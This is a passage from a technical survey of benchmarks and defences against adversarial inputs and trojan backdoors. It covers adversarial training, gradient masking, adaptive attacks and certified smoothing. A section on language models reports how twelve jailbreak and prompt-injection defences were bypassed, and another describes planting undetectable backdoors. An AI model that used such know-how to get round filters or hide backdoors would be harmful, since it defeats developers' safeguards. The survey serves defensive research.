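Benchmarks for adversarial inputs are better. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that tests every network on the same task with the same attack. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the attack can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, which is the usual limit. Other rankings limit the total change to an image or test robustness to common corruptions.

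RobustBench tests defences with AutoAttack, which combines four white-box and black-box methods. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four, which makes it harder for a defence to score well by defeating only one kind of attack. RobustBench also restricts which models it accepts, to exclude defences that make gradients useless to an attacker without making the network more robust. It accepts models with a mathematical proof of robustness, according to its project page.

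Developers may design networks specifically to resist a fixed attack. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that a score is too high. A stronger attack on a listed network can lower its score on the leaderboard.

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that the best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 66.56% in June 2021. The best network in Bunzel's 2026 study reached 75.28%, nearly 9 points higher on the same task. Such a direct comparison requires a fixed attack and perturbation limit.

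*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the limit of 8 levels is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors can find almost all the images that AutoAttack produces at that limit. This is a good reason not to use robust accuracy to predict how often attacks would succeed against a system that also has a detector. It is a weaker objection to the ranking, which compares how networks behave when an altered image reaches them. An attacker who expected a detector could also design the images to evade it, which AutoAttack doesn't try to do.

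### Why trojans have no equal standard

BackdoorBench also has a leaderboard, but it can't settle on one strongest attack as RobustBench does. A limit of 8 brightness levels defines the adversarial attacker's options, which AutoAttack can search for each network. A trojan attacker can choose any trigger, from a yellow square to a slight warp, with no agreed limit on its size. A trojan benchmark can therefore only test a list of triggers, and a good average on that list doesn't show how a defence would handle other triggers.

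Testing a new trojan attack also takes more work than testing a new adversarial attack. A trojan attack usually comes before the defence, so testers have to train new networks and run every defence on them again. With an adversarial attack, which comes after the defence, they can download an existing network and run the new attack on it. Researchers can download BackdoorBench's trojaned networks, which saves them from training their own when they test a new defence against old attacks but doesn't help with new attacks.

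Trojan defences also differ in what they produce, which may be a repaired network, a cleaned dataset or an alarm, and in the data and access the defender has. A trojan benchmark has to compare them despite these differences, whereas RobustBench's main rankings can use the same score for every entry because all of them are classifiers.

TrojAI, the U.S. competition for scanners, comes closest to a common standard because it covers only one task. Entrants examine a shared collection of networks, over 10,000 by Pang and colleagues' count, without knowing which attacks produced them. The competition can rank scanners fairly on that collection, but it can't rank repairs. Its attacks are also fixed, so nobody can adapt them to a particular scanner.

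Abad and colleagues propose that researchers maintain a public list of baseline results and report them in every paper. This would save much of the computing time now used to repeat old tests. Xu and colleagues' work suggests that each test should also include a clean network, trained in the same way as the trojaned one, so that readers can see how the defence affects a model without a trojan.

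## Whether hardening against one threat protects against the other

In experiments, adversarial training has made some trojans much stronger and almost eliminated others. MITRE's catalogue nevertheless lists model hardening as a mitigation for both adversarial inputs and inserted trojan triggers, and a comparison table with a single "robust" column also combines the two threats.

### Adversarial training that strengthened a trojan

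Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In their clean-label attack, they put a small sticker in the corner of some images of the target class and left the labels unchanged. The sticker covered 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and 21 × 21 on ImageNet.

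| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet, the attack almost never worked against the ordinary network but succeeded about two-thirds of the time against the hardened one. On CIFAR-10, hardening raised the success rate of even a single-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%. When Weng and colleagues cut the poisoning rate from 5% to 1%, the sticker succeeded 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training.

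They attribute this to the features each network uses. Adversarial training makes a network drop features that a small perturbation can reverse, so it depends more on those that survive every allowed change, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. To support this, they show saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. The hardened network's maps followed shapes a person would recognise.

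Clean-label attackers often add small adversarial changes to the poisoned images to make the trigger easier to learn. Adversarial training makes similar changes to every training image, so it may also make the trigger easier to learn.

Two of the results fit the proposed cause poorly. One trigger only removed the blue from a small region. Weng and colleagues class this change as a non-robust feature, yet adversarial training raised the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Adding denoising layers without adversarial training raised the sticker's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 99.6% while robust accuracy stayed at 0%, so a trojan can evidently get stronger without any gain in robustness. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, called the analysis of causes too preliminary.

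The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) suggested more narrowly that robust networks use different features and so tend to pick up triggers consistent with the class. This describes the evidence better, since the stickers were all on correctly labelled images. Patches on mislabelled images often succeed nearly every time against ordinary networks, which leaves little room for adversarial training to increase their success rate.

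### The opposite result on the same digits

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) also ran adversarial training on MNIST, with the same limit of 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel. They poisoned between 5% and 30% of the training set by adding an "X" to the top-left corner of digits and changing their labels to the target digit. After ordinary training, the trojan worked every time. After adversarial training, its success rate was at most 5% for nine of the ten possible target digits and 6% for the other.

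The trigger explains much of the difference from the sticker tests. Manoj and Blum limited the "X" to 0.3 per pixel, so it was among the changes the network was learning to resist. Suppose the training set contains a clean "3" and a copy with the "X" that the attacker has labelled "0". Adversarial training on the clean image requires the answer "3" for every version within the limit, including the one with the "X". The network can't fit both labels, and the clean images outnumber the poisoned ones.

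The training errors fit this account. With 15% of the data poisoned and "0" as the target, the network's predictions differed from 17% of the training labels, compared with 2% on clean data. It was therefore probably classifying nearly all the poisoned images as their true digit.

This also gives the developer a warning. The network's error rate on adversarially altered training images was 9% with clean data, 24% with 15% poisoning and 41% with 30%. A developer who expected about 9% could stop and inspect the data. But a sticker on a correctly labelled "7" creates no contradiction in the training data, so this check would probably miss the kind of poisoning Weng and colleagues used. Their sticker also presumably exceeded the limit, since a white mark on a black background changes a pixel by the full brightness range.

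In this experiment, one defence worked against both threats. Even with 30% poisoning, robust accuracy was between 80% and 87%, depending on the target digit, compared with about 91% on clean data. However, the trigger was faint, and it is unusually easy to train a robust network on MNIST.

### Matching the training to the trigger

Gao and colleagues varied the trigger and the kind of image changes used in adversarial training. They used per-pixel changes, which alter brightness, and spatial changes, which move pixels slightly. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a 3 × 3 checkerboard patch and a faint Hello Kitty overlay. The rows come from several experiments with different poisoning rates, so small differences between them mean little.

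| Training | Patch: attack success | Patch: clean accuracy | Overlay: attack success | Overlay: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 94.8% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Per-pixel, 4 levels out of 255 | – | – | 4.6% | 87.2% |
| Per-pixel, 12 levels | 100% | About 80% | – | – |
| Per-pixel, 16 levels | Near 0% | About 70% | – | – |
| Spatial | 3.0% | 84.2% | About 80% | – |
| Random changes of the matching kind | 45.0% | 83.7% | 56.9% | 86.9% |

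Per-pixel training with a small limit stopped the overlay trigger but not the patch trigger, and spatial training did the reverse. A developer who had tested only one trigger would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Training can break the link between a trigger and its label by showing the network similar patterns on correctly labelled images of other classes. The search for damaging changes in adversarial training does this automatically when its limit on pixel changes is large enough to approximate the trigger. Suppose an overlay mixes 10% of a cartoon into a photograph. Where the photograph has a brightness of 100 and the cartoon 180, the result is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 180 = 108. A search limited to 4 brightness levels can reproduce half of that change across the whole image. A white patch changes the same pixel from 100 to 255, a difference of 155 levels, so a search limited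 to 12 levels can reproduce less than a tenth of the change.

Spatial training seems to work differently. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts the patch, which would keep the network from learning a stable pattern. A tiny checkerboard is easy to distort because neighbouring pixels alternate between dark and light. The large shapes of an overlay probably survive small movements, which would explain why spatial training barely affected it. WaNet's slight warp was weak against both kinds of training, although its inventors designed it to be hard to notice.

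The search for damaging changes also matters. The last row of the table shows training on random changes, at a strength that gave about the same clean accuracy as the matching adversarial training. Attack success rates were more than ten times as high, so the benefit doesn't come simply from making the training images noisier.

The result at 16 levels is harder to explain, because a change of 16 levels is still far too small to reproduce a checkerboard. Gao and colleagues conclude that Weng and colleagues had overlooked the size of the limit, but Weng and colleagues did test a limit of 16 on CIFAR-10, in their supplement. The trojan succeeded 100% of the time, while clean accuracy fell to 62.8%. The two groups used different networks and poisoning rates. Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, which is half of the target class on CIFAR-10, and Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.5%,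 or a twentieth of the class. The heavier poisoning may be why the trojan survived, though neither group tested this. A larger per-pixel limit therefore can't be relied on to remove a patch trojan, and it greatly reduces clean accuracy.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several earlier experimental papers for the field's usual summary, that models hardened against some adversarial attacks "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks". This is too broad as a general rule, because the same per-pixel training that fails against a sticker can remove a faint overlay.

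### When the defender doesn't know the trigger

A developer who trains a road-sign classifier on photographs from the web doesn't know what trigger an attacker may have planted, so they can't choose training changes to suit it. Gao and colleagues therefore combined per-pixel changes of up to 2 levels with small spatial changes, a method they call composite adversarial training. Across seven triggers on CIFAR-10, it cut the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, and the highest rate for any trigger was 5.48%. The method requires neither clean data nor identification of the poisoned images.

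Composite training lowered average clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%, so the classifier made more than three times as many errors on ordinary images. In the same tests, Neural Attention Distillation stopped fewer attacks but reduced accuracy only half as much, though it needs clean images that this developer may not have. On CIFAR-100, composite training lowered clean accuracy from 75.9% to 56.2%, and attacks using an overlay of random noise still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

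Both parts of the combination are necessary. Other kinds of change could replace the per-pixel changes and give similar protection, but patches got through when the spatial part was removed. This suggests that composite training covers the triggers its parts can reach and may not cover others. The tests used only small patches. A plain yellow square the size of a Post-it note would look much the same after its pixels moved slightly, so a developer worried about that trigger would need to test it separately.

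Gao and colleagues also designed an attack that accounts for the defence. The attacker simulates the developer's adversarial training to optimise small changes to the poisoned images. Against adversarial training with a per-pixel limit of 8 levels, the attack succeeded at most 2.79% of the time. But even against an undefended network it succeeded at most 48.68% of the time, so it was fairly weak to begin with.

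None of these tests measured robust accuracy. Composite training includes per-pixel changes of only 2 levels, a quarter of the usual limit for adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10. The results are good evidence that adversarial training can stop several trojans, but they don't establish that the same network would withstand adversarial inputs.

### How a trojan changes adversarial inputs

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found a connection between the two threats that a defender can use. They computed adversarial inputs for trojaned networks without aiming at any particular wrong label. An ordinary ten-class network spread its errors about evenly over the classes, but a trojaned network gave more than 40% of the altered images the attacker's label, although none contained the trigger.

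The altered images also produced internal features similar to those of triggered images. Niu and colleagues suspect the search finds the neurons the trojan uses, because activating them is an easy way to cause an error. If so, adversarial images may activate neurons that fine-tuning on clean images can't change, and training on the adversarial images with correct labels can weaken the trojan.

Niu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning trojaned CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial images made from 5% of the clean training data, and then on the clean images themselves. The success rates of five attacks, including BadNets patches, fell from at least 98.96% to at most 1.39%, while average clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

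The repair probably succeeded where per-pixel training failed against patches because it used no poisoned images. Gao and colleagues' networks kept seeing the trigger with the attacker's label throughout training, which strengthened the link between the two as fast as adversarial training could weaken it. A developer with a small trusted dataset may therefore do better to repair the network afterwards with adversarial images than to rely on adversarial training on the suspect data.

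### A joint defence

Niu and colleagues turned this repair into a defence against both threats, called Progressive Unified Defense (PUD). It starts with a trojaned network and a sample of about 10% of the training data, which may itself contain poisoned images. An existing filter first removes the most suspicious images. PUD then repeats these steps:

1. Compute adversarial images for the current network and fine-tune it on them with the labels in the sample.
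2. Fine-tune it on the unaltered images to recover clean accuracy.
3. Average its weights with those from earlier rounds, which gives a steadier "teacher" network.
4. Remove images on which the teacher and the original trojaned network disagree, and run the filter again.
5. Train the network to get the removed images wrong, so that it unlearns their link to the attacker's label.

The fourth step works because a repaired network should assign a poisoned image its true label, while the trojaned network still assigns the attacker's label. As the trojan weakens, the first step becomes ordinary adversarial training and starts to make the network resistant to adversarial inputs.

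On CIFAR-10, PUD cut the success rates of five trojan attacks to between 0.31% and 1.44%, and average clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The next table compares PUD with standard adversarial training on resistance to adversarial inputs. The ImageNet test used ten classes.

| Dataset | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | PUD: clean accuracy | PUD: robust accuracy |
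|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.46% | 77.49% | 92.32% | 76.13% |
| Traffic signs | 92.16% | 70.77% | 98.45% | 68.46% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 94.31% | 79.18% | 94.54% | 79.89% |

PUD comes close to adversarial training in all three tests and keeps more clean accuracy, but the robust accuracies are suspiciously high. Both CIFAR-10 figures are above the 75.28% of the best RobustBench network in Bunzel's 2026 study, and a standard method from 2017 is unlikely to beat every network on that leaderboard. Niu and colleagues tested only with PGD and don't state the size of the perturbations, so their attack was probably much easier to resist. In another of their experiments, on a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended trojan, PUD's robust accuracy was 59.35%. PUD seems to protect against both threats, but its resistance to adversarial inputs still needs to be tested with a standard attack and a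 standard limit on perturbation size.

### Whether removing a trojan helps against adversarial inputs

Trojan removal alone probably won't make a network resist adversarial inputs. At best, it returns the network to the state it would have been in without the trojan, and ordinary training leaves almost no robust accuracy. In Niu and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 network that had never had a trojan had a robust accuracy of 0.01%. Hardening with MOTH doesn't make a network resist adversarial inputs either.

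Niu and colleagues provide a more direct test by adding the new parts of PUD one at a time to an earlier version of their method, which fine-tunes on adversarial images. The starting network had a Blended trojan and a robust accuracy of 0.24%.

| Method | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 1.15% | 50.64% |
| With unlearning of poisoned images | 0.48% | 50.67% |
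| With averaged weights | 0.84% | 56.74% |
| With the extra data filter | 1.02% | 61.13% |

Unlearning the poisoned images more than halved what was left of the trojan but didn't change robust accuracy. The data filter did very little against the trojan but improved robust accuracy the most, which Niu and colleagues think is because it left more images for adversarial fine-tuning. These results suggest that the gain in robustness came from training on adversarial images, but the test is limited because the trojan was already weak before the unlearning step.

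A developer can also apply a trojan defence to a network that is already adversarially trained. Weng and colleagues tried this with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, with a complex watermark as the trigger, the attack's success rate after the repair was 39.3% in an ordinary network and 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. They recommend the combination as a quick way to get both kinds of protection. However, the ordinary network had learned from mislabelled images and the adversarially trained one from correctly labelled images, so the kind of poisoning may explain some of the difference. They also didn't report robust accuracy after the repair, and fine-tuning could have reduced it.

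Finding the poisoned images worked much less well. When Weng and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, 50.1% of the images it removed were poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, 10.6% at 1% and 5.2% at 0.5%. The attacker had poisoned only the target class, and the poisoned shares of that class were 50%, 10% and 5%, so the method did about as well as picking images from the class at random. When they retrained the network on the remaining images at the 5% rate, the trojan still succeeded 97.1% of the time.

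## Attackers who know the defence, and mathematical guarantees

Better attacks can greatly lower a robustness score. One defence trained several image classifiers together so that they would make different mistakes. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by 1% of the brightness range. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the same networks again in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Larger steps cut the accuracy to 26%, a longer search to 10% and repeated attempts to 7%. Adding a different kind of attack reduced it to 0%.

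### Upper and lower bounds

Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly whatever an attacker does within the limit. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can try every change. An attack gives an upper bound, since a photograph that survives one attack may fall to a better one. A proof gives a lower bound. Certified accuracy counts only the inputs for which someone has proved that no allowed change can spoil the correct answer, and an input without a proof may still be safe. So

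certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the strongest attack found

Suppose a developer tests a sign classifier on 1,000 photographs. The classifier still labels 620 correctly under the strongest attack, and a proof guarantees that it will label 490 correctly under any attack within a set limit on changes to the image. The worst-case accuracy on these photographs is then between 49% and 62%, with 130 photographs undecided. These bounds hold only if both figures refer to the same network and the same limit.

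A weak attack still gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but the bound may be too high to be useful, as 48.4% was for networks whose worst-case accuracy was 0%. A tick for "robust" in a comparison table is usually even less informative. It means that a defence withstood some attack, but it gives no accuracy figure and often no limit on the attack, so it doesn't provide a bound.

### Defences that hid the gradient

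Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, as PGD does. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the network any more robust, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, if a filter rounds every pixel to one of 8 brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero and the attack has no direction to follow, but changes that fool the network still exist.

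Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for gradient masking in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven defences relied on masking, which came from rounding and similar operations, from randomness, or from computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

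| Defence and dataset | What it changes | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy when retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Input and weights | 80% | 30% |
| Compression, quilting and other transformations, ImageNet | Input | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Input | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Input | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, MNIST | Input | – | 55% |
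| Randomly switching off neurons, CIFAR-10 | The network's computation | – | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, CIFAR-10 | Nothing; raises an alarm | – | 5% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | Weights | Claim held | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 16% | 15% |

The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training, while five of the seven that relied on masking altered the input. This is good evidence that adversarial training worked better than the preprocessing methods of the time, though it comes from nine papers at one conference.

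Masking can also spoil adversarial training, as it did with thermometer encoding. This defence replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, then trains the network on attacks adapted to that format. Those attacks were weak, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks. Its accuracy under attack is 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training with no encoding.

Readers can often spot masking in a paper's own results. An attacker who sees the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, but the white-box attack left the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy at 80%, while inputs computed on a different network cut it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, or an attack that sometimes fails even when it can change the image without limit.

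### Adaptive tests that were too weak

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. By 2020, most inventors of defences were running such attacks on their own work. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They write that almost all thirteen had been tested with adaptive attacks, although they report in their case studies that three had not.

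About seven of the thirteen defences changed how the networks were trained or built, three altered the inputs, and three were detectors. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Kind | Claimed | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Hardening | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | Hardening | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |
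| Classifier built from adversarially trained detectors | Hardening with detection | 55% accuracy | 37% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Preprocessing and hardening | 50% accuracy | 32% |
| Mixup inference | Preprocessing | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| The Odds Are Odd | Detection | 71.4% of attacks caught | 0% |

Hardening defences did no better here than the others, so changing a model's weights does not indicate that a defence will survive a determined attacker. Some additions lowered accuracy under attack. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, reached 32%, compared with over 40% for the same network with adversarial training alone. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images, added at most 1.4 points to the 42.5% of the network it was protecting.

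The inventors' adaptive tests often failed for simple reasons. Some stopped the search too early, some reused an attack designed for another defence, and some maximised a quantity that could rise without causing an error. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. This is a problem for RobustBench, which uses a fixed attack, because such an attack gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy for unusual designs than for ordinary ones.

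The retested figures are also upper bounds. The true figure for the classifier that fell to 37% may be lower, and Tramèr and colleagues say that tests of an uncertified defence will always be empirical.

### Twelve defences for language models

In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that a language model produces something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences against these threats, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The tests used automated searches that learned from each failed attempt, and a public contest with more than 500 participants.

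| Kind of defence | Defences | Earlier result | Attack success when retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | – | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
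| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Almost no missed attacks for Data Sentinel | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% to 95% for MELON |

Prompting defences are a kind of preprocessing that adds instructions or markers around the input. Training defences change the model's weights. Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. Secret-knowledge defences are detectors that run a hidden test, such as checking whether the model can still repeat a secret word after reading the input.

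Training did no better than filtering, and the lowest success rate in the table for an attack without inside knowledge was against a filter. The fairest comparison is between MetaSecAlign and the four filters, because all five faced a similar search attack on the same set of tasks. Attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 71% to over 90% of the time against the filters. This comparison is still rough, because the filters raised more false alarms than the other defences, and Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

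All three training defences taught the model to resist attacks prepared in advance. The tests included no defence that generates new attacks against the model's current weights during training, which is the only kind of training that has given image classifiers lasting robustness. The results are therefore not evidence against that kind of training.

### Whether real attackers are this strong

Some defenders reply that these attackers know too much or work too hard. The researchers who devised the image transformations in the 2018 tests suggested that quilting, which rebuilds a photograph from patches of clean ones, might be stronger if the attacker didn't know the exact process. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and let the search attack see each filter's confidence score, advantages that a thief who gets three tries at a company's email assistant doesn't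 have.

The objection is right about how often attacks will succeed in practice. A 96% success rate after a long search doesn't mean 96% of real attempts would work. The tests also didn't allow for an operator blocking an account that submits hundreds of suspicious messages. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as a useful but limited way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

This argument does much less to support the original claims. Most of those were claims of robustness, and a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors isn't robust in that sense. Knowing how the defence worked also mattered less than one might expect. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge. In the contest, people with limited information beat every defence they faced. Claims that an attack would take too much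 computation have also held up poorly. The inventors of random resizing dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible", and Athalye and colleagues then carried it out.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate ends this contest for the changes it covers, because it applies to every attack within the limit, including those that nobody has invented. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of a photograph. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the photograph without changing the result. In its simplest form, the radius is

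R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The radius measures the whole alteration, as the root of its summed squares, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 noisy copies of a stop sign as "stop". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 0.87. Φ⁻¹(0.87) is about 1.13, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.13, or about 0.56. If the lower bound were only 0.55, the radius would be about 0.06.

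The formula comes from considering the easiest network to fool among those that would produce this vote. That network separates "stop" from everything else with a flat boundary, 1.13 standard deviations from the photograph. An attacker who moves the photograph straight towards that boundary must move it 0.56 before the vote is evenly split. Any other network with the same vote is at least as hard to fool, so the proof doesn't depend on the weights.

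Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of classifications on ImageNet as correct for every change to the input smaller than 0.5. They report that no other certified defence was feasible on that dataset at the time.

A radius of 0.56 is small. In a 32 × 32 colour photograph, it allows every colour value to change at once by about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, compared with the usual limit of 8 on CIFAR-10. In a 224 × 224 photograph, it allows less than half a level. A sticker that covers 10 × 10 pixels and shifts each colour value by half its range has a size of 8.7, more than fifteen times the radius. The certificate does not cover such a sticker, or any rotation, blur or warp that exceeds the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise.

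The guarantee is also probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, because the system estimates the vote from a sample. It covers only the vote, so a developer who removes the noisy copies to save time loses the guarantee.

Most importantly for trojans, the radius shows only that the answer is stable. Certified accuracy also checks the answer against the correct label, but only for the photographs in the test set. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that a malicious trainer can corrupt a network's answers everywhere around a chosen input. The network then gives the noisy copies the same wrong label, and the certificate confirms that a small change to the input won't alter that label.

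### A certificate against poisoning

A vote can also give a guarantee against poisoned training data. Suppose a developer sorts the training photographs into 50 groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the photograph itself, trains a separate network on each group, and has the networks vote. Each poisoned photograph is in only one group, so it can affect only one vote. If 35 networks answer "stop" and 15 answer "speed limit", nine poisoned photographs could at most change the result to 26 against 24, so the answer is the same as it would have been without them.

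This works for any trigger, however large, because the guarantee depends on how many photographs are poisoned, not on what the trigger looks like. The limit of nine is far below the 115 that Chen and colleagues added to a face-recognition dataset. Using more groups would raise the limit but leave each network with less training data.

Smoothing also gives some protection against triggers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) analyse a version that neutralises a trojan if the defender knows a limit on how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can choose a larger trigger, and adding enough noise to mask it may ruin the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

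### Trojans that no efficient test can find

The same 2022 paper is better known for proving that some trojans are undetectable. The attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer. One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a simple procedure can check. The company adds this check to an honest classifier, so that the output changes whenever the input contains a valid signature. The signature can be hidden in details as small as the last digits of a loan amount. A customer who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the honest and altered classifiers differ. Seeing some triggered inputs wouldn't help the customer make new ones.

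This construction works for any model, but the proof holds only if the customer doesn't inspect the weights. A second construction hides the trojan even from a customer who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that start it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, one based on random features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. They haven't shown it for the deep networks that companies use.

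Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, as most cryptography does. They also imply that a dishonest trainer could deliver a classifier that nobody can distinguish from one that is perfectly robust to adversarial inputs, even though every input has a small change that flips the classifier's answer.

These results depend on how the attacker plants the trojan. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, as in ordinary dirty-label poisoning. If training on 10,000 labelled examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 10,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

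Experiments on four language models agreed with this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the trojaned models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16, both did no better than chance. The defender needs many labelled triggers, which a company with a suspect model rarely has. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a scanner will detect a trojan or that a repair will remove it.

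### Removing a trojan without finding it

In a 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues explain how a defender might remove an undetectable trojan. They compare removing one to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60 = 77, then 25 − 60 = 65 (modulo 100), and finally 77 + 65 = 42. Each round goes wrong about 39% of the time, since it needs three correct answers. But the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result, which will almost always be 42. This works even if the program always gets 17 + 25 wrong, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

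A trojan resembles such an error, since the model is right on most inputs and wrong on those the attacker has chosen. The defender queries the model on random inputs and works out the answer for the suspect input from the outputs. Each query, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input, and the attacker can't corrupt the model's outputs on many of those without ruining its accuracy. Smoothing, by contrast, queries only inputs close to the suspect one, and the attacker may have corrupted the outputs on all of them.

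For this to work, the correct labels must follow a pattern that links distant inputs, as addition does. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the suspect model's internals and don't need its weights. The method isn't available for the sign classifier, because nobody has shown that road-sign labels follow such a pattern. Its inventors also call their evidence preliminary.

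### What the theorems imply for detection and hardening

A buyer who distrusts the company that trained a model can't treat a clean scan as proof of safety, because for some models no efficient scanner could do better than random guessing. This is a reason not to rely on detection alone, but it doesn't show that hardening works better. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that signature-based trojans can survive further training by gradient descent, so fine-tuning offers no guarantee either.

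Only some versions of removal without detection count as hardening. The version for yes-or-no functions does, because it produces a new model. The versions for linear and polynomial functions leave the old model's weights unchanged and only combine its answers for one input at a time.

Whether the theorems apply depends more on who trained the model than on the kind of defence. A developer who trains on photographs from the web controls the weights and the random numbers, so an attacker who only supplies data cannot use either undetectable construction. The buyer of a finished model has no such protection. One remedy in the 2022 paper is for the buyer to supply the random numbers and require a proof that the company ran the agreed training correctly. That would suit a buyer who is only renting computing power, but most buyers also rely on the company to decide how to train the model.

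## Hardened language models in use

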